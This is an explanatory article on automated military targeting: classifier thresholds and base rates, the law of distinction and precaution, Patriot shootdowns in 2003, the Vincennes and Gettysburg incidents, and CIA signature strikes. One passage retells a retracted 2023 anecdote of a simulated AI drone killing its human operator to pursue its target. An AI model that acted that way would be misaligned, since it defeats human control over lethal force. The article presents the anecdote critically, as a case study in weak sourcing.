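# Targets Chosen from Patterns: Incidents in Which Automated Targeting Acted on Limited Data

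## How a machine selects a target from a pattern

Target selection is the military task of deciding which person, vehicle or object to attack. Soldiers and intelligence analysts long did this by looking at the target or at evidence about it. Over the past half-century, armed forces have passed parts of the task to sensors and software. An air defence radar sorts objects in the sky into aircraft and missiles. A program ranks mobile phone users by how closely their habits resemble those of known militants. A drone uses computer vision, software that detects and labels objects in images or video, to mark anything with the outline of a tank. These systems all follow much the same procedure. They measure certain features of a person or object, compare them with those of a known type and, if the resemblance is close enough, treat the person or object as a member of that type.

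A person or vehicle can match a pattern without being what the pattern is meant to identify. An airliner can fly at the same speed and on the same heading as a bomber, and a taxi driver can make the same trips in a week as a courier. A machine that works exactly as intended can therefore still select the wrong target. Whether anyone notices depends on what the people around it know and how much time they have to check.

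### From measurement to attack

Specialists call the stored description of the known type a target profile. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, defines it as the set of conditions under which a sensor-based system will apply force. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, gives as examples the shape, heat signature, radar signature, speed or direction of a type of military vehicle. A landmine also has a target profile, which consists only of weight, and no person reviews the match before the mine explodes.

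More elaborate systems add steps, which the legal scholar Wolf (2025) separates in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. People first decide which class of persons or objects they may lawfully attack, such as the members of a certain armed group. They then choose a method for finding its members and the features by which to recognise them. A classifier, a program that assigns items to categories based on their measured features, then processes the population. Many classifiers score each item by how closely it matches the category. The operators set a threshold, and every item that scores above it counts as a match. A person may then check the match and approve or reject it. If the match is an individual whose whereabouts are unknown, a person or a system still has to find that individual before an attack. This search can fail even when the classifier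 has correctly identified a man as a fighter, for example if the locating system points to a house he left a month ago.

Much depends on which features the machine measures. Some features themselves make a target lawful, and Wolf calls these legally determinative. If people may attack a man because he is carrying munitions for an armed group, for example, a sensor that detects him doing so is measuring such a feature. Far more often, the machine measures a proxy, a feature that tends to accompany the legally determinative one. A uniform is the classic proxy. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, whatever they wear, but in a war between regular armies, uniforms indicate membership so reliably that an attacker can usually ignore the exceptions. Members of armed groups who live among civilians wear no uniform, and many try to show no reliable sign of membership.

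In such wars, only a combination of weak signs remains to identify a target. Wolf gives an invented example with ten signs. A person who shows all ten has a 90% probability of belonging to the target class. With nine, the probability is 80% or 75%, depending on which sign is missing, and with eight it is 70%. A single contrary sign can reduce the probability to 0.1%. If 99% of the people who match a profile completely are real targets, but only half of all real targets match it completely, a strict threshold spares most civilians but misses half the fighters. If commanders lower the threshold to a 90% match, they find more fighters but also select more civilians who happen to show most of the signs. No threshold removes both errors, and people choose between them even where every later step is automatic.

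### The arithmetic of rare targets

A false positive is an item that the system wrongly places in the target category. Reports about targeting software often give a single "error rate", which can mean at least two things. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the system wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are targets. A system with a low false positive rate can still have low precision, because precision also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets in the population searched.

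In a hypothetical example, a system searches the records of 1,000,000 people, 1% of whom are fighters. It flags 90% of the fighters and only 5% of everyone else, which amounts to 9,000 fighters and 49,500 people who are not fighters.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Others | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

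Of the 58,500 people on the list, 9,000 are fighters. Precision is therefore about 15%, and a person picked at random from the list is a civilian more than five times out of six. Yet the system has put 949,500 of the million people in the right category, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. The list is mostly civilians because non-fighters outnumber fighters by 99 to 1, so wrongly listing even a small share of them adds more names than there are fighters.

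If b is the base rate, s the share of real targets that the system flags and f the false positive rate, then precision equals bs / (bs + (1 − b)f). Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% raises precision to about 65%. Searching a narrower population has a similar effect. In a district where one person in ten is a fighter, the original system, with its 5% false positive rate, reaches 67%. This is one reason a classifier can perform reasonably well on a short list of suspects and badly on a whole country.

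Human review can also repair the list, but in this example it would have to be very accurate. For nine in ten of the people left on the list to be fighters, reviewers would have to remove about 48,500 of the 49,500 civilians, or 98%, without removing a single fighter. They could hardly do so by glancing at the same data that led to the classifier's errors. They would need additional information about each person, and time to find it.

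Even careful writers use one term for both measures. Wolf uses "rate of false positives" both for the share of non-targets who are flagged and for the share of flagged people who are not targets. In the invented example, the first is 5% and the second is 85%. A claim that a system is "wrong in 10% of cases" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases the percentage refers to and who counted them.

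### What "limited data" can mean

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write that military AI needs relevant, complete and accurate data, which is seldom available on battlefields. They add that it tends to fail in tasks or surroundings other than those it was designed for.

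The simplest data shortage is having too few examples. An intelligence service that knows of thirty couriers has only thirty patterns to generalise from, and some of what the couriers share will be coincidence, perhaps living in the same valley or using the same phone company. A classifier cannot separate these coincidences from the traits that distinguish couriers. More examples help only if their labels are right. Labels usually come from earlier human judgements, and if analysts once marked a shopkeeper as a fighter, the program will flag more people like the shopkeeper. Wrong labels also make the measured error rate unreliable, because testers have to compare the output with a record of who really was a fighter, and often the only such record contains the same mistakes.

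Records also go out of date. Phones change hands, people leave armed groups, and military buildings become clinics. An entry that was correct when an analyst typed it may no longer be, but the software will still match against it. The ICRC points out that a soldier can even go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight.

The last kind of shortage is the hardest to fix, because the data may be plentiful, recent and accurate and still have no bearing on a person's legal status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who means to help the enemy is participating directly in hostilities and may be attacked while that participation lasts, but one who steals for private gain remains protected. A camera would record the same theft in either case. Likewise, a soldier laying down a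 rifle and one about to shoulder it may look alike to a sensor, and a sharper camera would not resolve either ambiguity.

### Three arrangements of people and machines

Automatic air defence has been in service for decades. Missiles arrive too fast for the crew to discuss each one, so the crew switches on a system that can select and fire at whatever its sensors classify as a threat. The ICRC (2016) describes a broad group of such weapons that protect against incoming objects rather than people. Armed forces mostly use them where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can break off the attack. The operator has only the seconds between classification and launch to do so.

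A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to approve. Its output is a list, a mark on a map or an alert, and a person must act on it before an attack happens. Blanchard and Bruun write that a false positive in a weapon that fires by itself leads directly to an attack unless something intervenes, whereas one in a decision-support system does harm only if a person accepts it. Human approval offers less protection when users cannot challenge what they see or are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC accepts such tools on the condition that they support human decision-making and do not hinder or replace it.

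An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some loitering munitions, explosive drones that wait over an area and dive onto a target, can work this way. The person who launches one knows the type of target, the area and perhaps the time limit, but according to the ICRC (2026) cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike.

The same weapon can fall into different categories depending on how it is used, so knowing what it can do does not establish what it did in a particular incident. An air defence battery meets the definition of an autonomous weapon when it is in automatic mode. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an automatic mode, in which the system does. Policy can also change a weapon's category. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions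 Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, describes drones that could carry out a whole attack alone but whose users reportedly leave the final decision to an operator.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy classifies these weapons by the operator's role. The governing directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, distinguishes autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons that an operator can halt, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that the US government has deliberately left flexible. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, and the ICRC also excludes decision-support tools from its definition.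 Software that ranks people for attack can therefore fall outside rules written for autonomous weapons, even if it strongly influences the choice of whom to kill.

*Defining Autonomy* (2026), written by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues for closing that gap by counting software itself as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator. It appeared after a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Practice may be changing too. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 foresees AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

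### The legal rules

The most important rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, but much of it restates customary law, which binds every state. Wolf considers it likely that the duty to verify, discussed below, is part of customary law.

The first rule, distinction, requires an attacker to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always meets this test, but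 a house, bridge or lorry meets it only because of its use, location or purpose, which a profile of its outward shape will not contain. According to the ICRC's summary of the rules, even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

The ICRC's online casebook entry *Civilian person* gives the rule in Article 50 that if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must consider that person a civilian. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. The treaty sets no percentage at which doubt ends, and the ICRC maintains that no formula could fully replace the judgement, so a score of 80 out of 100 is not a legal finding. Even without a set percentage, it is hard to see how a flag from the invented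 system described above could displace the presumption on its own, because it leaves an 85% chance that the person is a civilian.

Article 57 puts the principle into practice. Queguiner's study of precautions in attack treats it as the primary source on the subject. It requires constant care to spare civilians. Under its duty to verify, those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible if the harm it would prevent outweighs the burden on the military, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. If two in every ten people on a list are civilians, a slower method that halves the error will probably be obligatory, but if the figure is one in a hundred, the same delay would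 prevent much less harm.

Wolf also argues that the duty applies throughout the sequence, from the people who chose the features and set the threshold to those who locate the target. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, during the Kosovo war, supports this view. The planners had mistaken the embassy for a different building and never judged the embassy itself to be a lawful target. If the law required care only in deciding what kinds of things may be attacked, an attacker could meet that requirement and still lawfully bomb the wrong building through careless identification. The argument is persuasive, though how it applies to particular systems remains in dispute.

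### How far to trust the evidence

Armed forces rarely publish how they select targets, so most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from four kinds of sources, which vary in value.

An official inquiry ranks highest as evidence because investigators can obtain the system's logs, question the crew under their own names and test the equipment. However, the armed force that made the error often runs the inquiry, and the public may see only a summary. A leaked document comes next, because it records what an organisation wrote before anyone had a reason to defend it. But a slide about a program is poor evidence that a particular strike depended on the program. Examined wreckage can establish that a drone carried a camera, a processor and certain software, but it may not show whether the software or a distant pilot chose the target unless the records survive. Anonymous testimony ranks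 lowest because readers cannot test the witness's access or motives, although several independent accounts that agree in detail deserve much more weight than one. Such testimony is sometimes the only source on daily practice. Wolf bases a whole analysis on a magazine's account of an Israeli system, while warning that the factual basis of that account is debated.

The order of sources is only a guide, because a thin inquiry can be less useful than a good leak. Each source also has to be judged by what it could have observed, and a story from 2023 shows what can happen when nobody does this.

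At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat in London on 23 and 24 May of that year, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone ordered to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say over each attack and sometimes refused it. In his account, the drone killed the operator who was keeping it from its goal. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* and The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* both presented the episode as a test, though The War Zone later added a correction.

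No such test had taken place. Hamilton told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment". Task & Purpose reported that an Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also denied that the service had conducted such a simulation. The Air Force had an interest in the matter, so its denial alone would have been weak evidence, but Hamilton, the only witness, also withdrew the claim.

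Hamilton appeared to be an excellent source because he was senior, named, on the record and in charge of the relevant work. But the story did not describe an actual event. It came with no date for the test, no log and no second participant, and a reporter who had asked for any of these would probably have uncovered the mistake in an afternoon. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible. He may well be right, but this is a prediction about how a badly designed system might behave, and the first reports had presented it as something a machine had done.

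## Patriot missile batteries and friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system, designed to shoot down aircraft and later upgraded to stop short-range ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three airmen. British and American investigators examined both losses, and their findings show in unusual detail how a human crew came to act on a computer's error.

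### How a battery classifies a radar track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The radar follows an object, and the computer records its speed, altitude and flight path as a track. The computer compares the track with profiles of known threats, including ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen.

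The battery also sends a coded query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of an answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't answer either.

The crew's role depends on which of Patriot's two modes the battery is in. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in automatic mode the crew can stop a launch but has few other chances to influence the process. Engineers had adapted this mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and far more crowded airspace, where objects are easier to confuse.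 The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when batteries used it against Iraqi Scud missiles.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

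The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The symbol was the Tornado, whose flight profile as it descended matched the computer's criteria for such a missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

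An IFF reply would have prevented the classification. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado did not answer. Ground crew had checked its transponder before the engines started, yet the board found no firm evidence that it had responded to any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Crews had procedures for flying without IFF, but they could follow them only if they knew about the fault. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Loading them would not have saved the aircraft if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, but the board judged that their absence made the accident more likely.

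People elsewhere had a better picture of the air traffic than the battery's crew did. The battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon was choosing its own targets. A wider view of the airspace would probably have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

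The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The board says the crew decided to engage and launched the missile, which means people approved a target that a machine had selected. But the board's summary does not give the firing mode, and Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The crew's decision may therefore have consisted of letting the launch go ahead.

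US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired within their rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), published by the US military's media service. The British board gave a broader explanation, listing eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the battery or the way the Army used it. The board's explanation is more convincing, because the failed transponder explains why the Tornado did not identify itself but not why the computer's criteria for a missile also fitted a fighter-bomber coming in to land.

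### The F/A-18 and the missile that was not there

Two days later, a US Air Force F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site after receiving a warning that a radar was targeting the aircraft. The pilot fired a missile, which hit the battery without causing casualties.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had tried to make time to recheck a target before any launch. Hawley writes that they put the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode, so a battery could process a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

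On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18C back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk when the Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile. There was no missile; according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, adds that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could generate these "ghost tracks" from their own pulses.

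The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare for an engagement and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Because they were, the first available launcher fired once the launchers were ready. The type of interceptor Hawley describes switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. The seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to White's aircraft instead. Dennis White, the pilot's father, told CBS News in *The Patriot Flawed?* that the Navy believed his son had seen the missiles coming and turned, and that they had followed him.

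On this account, no one chose to attack the F/A-18 or knowingly authorised a launch. The battery acted as an autonomous weapon because an officer misunderstood the effect of an order. The Tornado was destroyed through a different error, in which the system misclassified a real aircraft. Tighter criteria for recognising missiles might have saved the Tornado, but they would not necessarily have removed the false track in the F/A-18 case, which already looked like a ballistic missile.

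The public evidence for this sequence is weaker than for the Tornado. Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings. The published summary said that two batteries had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but NBC News's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* noted that the summary gave no reason for the mistake. The detailed explanation comes from Hawley, who worked on the Army's later study of Patriot crews and spoke with its investigators, but wrote in a personal capacity 14 years afterwards.

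Other reports make a ghost track plausible. According to *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied Patriot units, found that false missile tracks appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion. CBS News also quotes an Army report of nonexistent ballistic missiles at "various Patriot locations throughout the theater". The computers usually corrected these errors themselves.

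An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the order, because it found there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight and thought the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its defence against missiles a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Counting the two friendly aircraft, Patriots made eleven engagements, two of them mistaken. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in twelve engagements, but that includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire.

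Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each of those nine enemy missiles. Targets this rare create the problem described earlier for lists of suspected fighters. A system that mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would produce about ten false missiles, more than the number of real ones. The board estimated that, with some 60 batteries deployed, Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare failures could be fatal.

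The board found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. Exercises had revealed the problem before the war, and the board was "puzzled" that no one had fixed it. CBS News reports that the military confirmed Patriot friendly-fire problems in exercises with simulated missiles in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, real missiles would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s.

The board also found that air defence systems did not reliably share information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, it criticised how the Army operated Patriot. Procedures were largely automatic and operators learned to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended repairs to IFF and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training.

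### Why supervisors seldom intervene

The value of more human control depends on what crews can do with it. In early 2004, Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the problem. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Vane was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation" among Patriot crews. In an email quoted by Hawley, Vane described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

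Hawley regards this as a predictable result of making people supervise a machine instead of operating it. Operators' attention drifts during long, uneventful shifts, and because the system is usually right, they stop making checks that seem unnecessary. They also get less practice operating the system themselves. When something odd appears, they notice it late and have to work out what is happening in the airspace before they can decide whether to overrule the computer. In a Patriot control station, they may have less than a minute to do this.

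Hawley concludes that an inadequately trained crew makes an automated system "a de facto fully automated system". The operators can still stop a launch but lack the knowledge to use that power well. After the 1991 war, the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience, and much of the remaining instruction was routine drills. Hawley wanted operators to learn from difficult cases that would show them when the system was likely to be wrong.

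Hawley is therefore less optimistic than the Defense Science Board about human oversight. Both wanted crews to question the system, but Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated weapon even after good training. Hawley also does not want to return to full manual control, because a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who distrusted the computer too much. Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in 1992 and so had some stake in being proved right, but the British findings on training support the same conclusion.

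After the loss of the F/A-18, the US Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The Army later changed its training so that crews practised questioning the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that overall training time had not grown substantially, and that similar errors still occurred in software tests when events did not follow the script.

### Iran Air flight 655

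On 3 July 1988, fifteen years before the Patriot losses, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 while in the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Despite receiving correct data, the ship's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles. The ship's Aegis combat system tracks and classifies aircraft and can automate much of an engagement, but in this case people identified the target and decided to fire.

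The official investigation, which *Machine Failing* summarises, found that Aegis data correctly showed the aircraft climbing. But the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. Investigators blamed human error under stress, including "scenario fulfillment", a tendency to misread evidence to fit an attack people already expect.

*Machine Failing* puts more weight on the design. The display had no indicator of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, recalled arguing for such an indicator in the 1970s. Some analysts think the crew misread the falling distance to the airliner as a falling altitude.

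Another possible explanation is a change in the track number, the label the crew used for the aircraft. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have received accurate figures for the Navy aircraft, which was descending. No one has established which of these explanations is right. If the last one is, the classification "human error" would be rather misleading, since the crew's mistake would have been to assume that the number still referred to the same aircraft.

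### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The problems of identification and crew awareness reappeared in the Red Sea. Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. Both crew members of one jet ejected before it went down, and they survived. The other missile passed within one or two aircraft lengths of a second jet. Air Force Times reports in *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

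The strike group had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. The Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The returning jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the team in the combat information centre took them for cruise missiles. A person then decided to fire. The available accounts suggest that people misidentified the jets from incomplete data, rather than that Aegis started the attack by itself.

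Several sources of data had failed together. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation on repeated faults in the ship's IFF and in Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working. A helicopter landing had also forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage, and the radar on an airborne early warning aircraft was malfunctioning. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing at the time. It also states that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the faults or with the passages The War Zone quotes.

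The Navy nevertheless placed most of the blame on people, above all the commanding officer. Its investigators called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), and criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. They held that the captain had enough information overall to avoid the error and could have understood and reduced the risks from the faulty equipment and the poorly prepared crew. They also faulted the preparation, as the Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident and had taken no part in planning the night's strikes.

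The public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor integration, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the strike group as contributing factors. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the software problem affecting IFF existed across the surface fleet, and another said more than $55 million had been spent on Aegis corrections since the incident. The equipment clearly played a larger part than the summary suggests, but the Navy redacted so much that it is difficult to judge how much the captain could have known. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who endorsed the investigation as fleet commander, also accepted some responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group.

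## Phone records, behaviour patterns and US drone strikes

The CIA officers who ran the American drone campaign in Pakistan often had weeks to judge a target, whereas a Patriot crew had about a minute to judge a symbol on a screen. The CIA's drones could watch a house near the Afghan border for hundreds of hours, while the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, gathered phone records from across the country. The officers could see much of what people did but often didn't know who they were, and in many cases they attacked based on behaviour alone.

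### Signature strikes

A signature strike is an attack on unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern linked to militants. *Why the U.S. Doesn’t Always Know Who It’s Killing in Drone Strikes* (Childress and Boghani, 2015) contrasts it with a targeted strike, for which officials have chosen a specific person. The practice in Pakistan began in early 2008 under President George W. Bush. Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* quotes a news report from that February saying that operators no longer had to confirm a militant leader's identity and could attack a convoy that looked like one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if the risk to civilians seemed low. By the summer the threshold had dropped further, to what one official called "a sort of 'reasonable man' standard". President Obama kept the policy and extended it to Yemen in 2012.

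Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) includes an abstract in which the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller says that the vast majority of US drone attacks are signature strikes.

The US government never published the list of behaviours that could make an unidentified man a target. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen as Drone Targets?* compiled one from what officials, mostly unnamed, had told reporters over the years. It includes assembling a car bomb, entering or leaving a known al-Qaeda compound, travelling by truck with other armed men towards the war in Afghanistan, and "consorting with known militants". Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, gave the loosest definition, "a male between the ages of 20 and 40".

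The behaviours on this list vary greatly in what they reveal about a person's legal status. Building a car bomb can make someone a lawful target, but a person who visits a militant may be a recruit, a relative or a repairman. Heller examined 14 such signatures and accepted attacks on unknown people transporting weapons and on known al-Qaeda compounds, according to CNAS (2013), a Washington think tank. Heller thought that whether "facilitating terrorist activity" could justify an attack depended on what the United States took the phrase to cover.

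People made these judgements, and no public evidence suggests that software chose the targets. PBS's *Inside the CIA's Kill List* describes analysts at the agency's Counterterrorism Center working through informants' reports, intercepted calls, satellite images and hours of drone video. From August 2010 the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, personally approved every strike in Pakistan.

It is hard to tell how often the strikes killed people by mistake, partly because of how the government reportedly counted the dead. Zenko quotes a 2012 *New York Times* account in which officials said the administration treated all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. The White House denied this in its 2013 guidelines. If the account was right, a man killed by mistake would normally have been recorded as a militant, and the agency would have had little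 chance of learning its error rate.

### The compound in the Shawal Valley

In mid-January 2015, CIA drones fired missiles at a guarded compound in north-western Pakistan. The strike killed several al-Qaeda members and two hostages: Warren Weinstein, a 73-year-old American development expert, and Giovanni Lo Porto, a 37-year-old Italian aid worker. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Deaths of 2 Western hostages won’t end U.S. drone strikes* (2015), the CIA believed that a senior al-Qaeda figure was there with aides but did not know the identity of anyone inside.

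Under Obama's 2013 rules, officials had to be nearly certain that al-Qaeda leaders used the compound and that the attack would harm no civilians, according to The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest, 4/23/2015* (2015). They were right about the compound. To assess the risk to civilians, they relied on hundreds of hours of surveillance, which was almost continuous in the last days. Just before the strike, analysts were sure that the compound had exactly four occupants, but on drone video afterwards they watched people carry six bodies out of the rubble, according to a *Washington Post* report reprinted by the Press Herald.

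The captors had probably kept the hostages underground. An Italian autopsy found no blast wounds on Lo Porto, which suggests suffocation, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Sorry for killing your son, CIA tells drone strike victim’s family* (2016). Andrea Saccucci, the family's lawyer, found it hard to believe that the two men had spent a month below ground without coming up. But if they had, more filming would not have helped, because the cameras could show only people who came outside. The analysts assumed that the people they could see were the only ones there.

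Officials told the *Post* that this was a signature strike. Saccucci was less sure after a private briefing in 2016, at which US officials spoke of specific people they had watched for a long time. The two descriptions are compatible, since an analyst can follow the same man for weeks without learning his name. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* presented the compound as the target and said nobody had specifically targeted Ahmed Farouq, the al-Qaeda leader who died there and turned out to be American.

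The officials also told the family, who accepted a US payment of €1.2 million in August 2016, that independent analysts had reviewed the operation and found that everyone had followed the guidelines. If the review was right, the fault lay in what the guidelines allowed to count as near certainty. Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought a stricter standard of proof might end such operations. Obama had indicated in 2013 that the CIA would stop signature strikes in Pakistan after 2014, but officials quoted by NDTV (2015) admitted that nobody had enforced the deadline.

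This error is well documented because the dead were Western hostages whose governments were looking for them. Their deaths led to an autopsy in Rome and a White House briefing, which would not have happened for a Pakistani villager killed in the same way.

### How SKYNET scored phones

Drones can watch only a few places at a time, while phone records cover nearly everyone who carries a phone. SKYNET was an NSA program that searched these records for suspicious people. It used metadata, which shows when and where a phone made contact, and with which number, but not what anyone said. The former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked two presentations about the program, and The Intercept published them in May 2015. The more detailed one, NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), dates from 5 June 2012 and reports an experiment in finding couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders.

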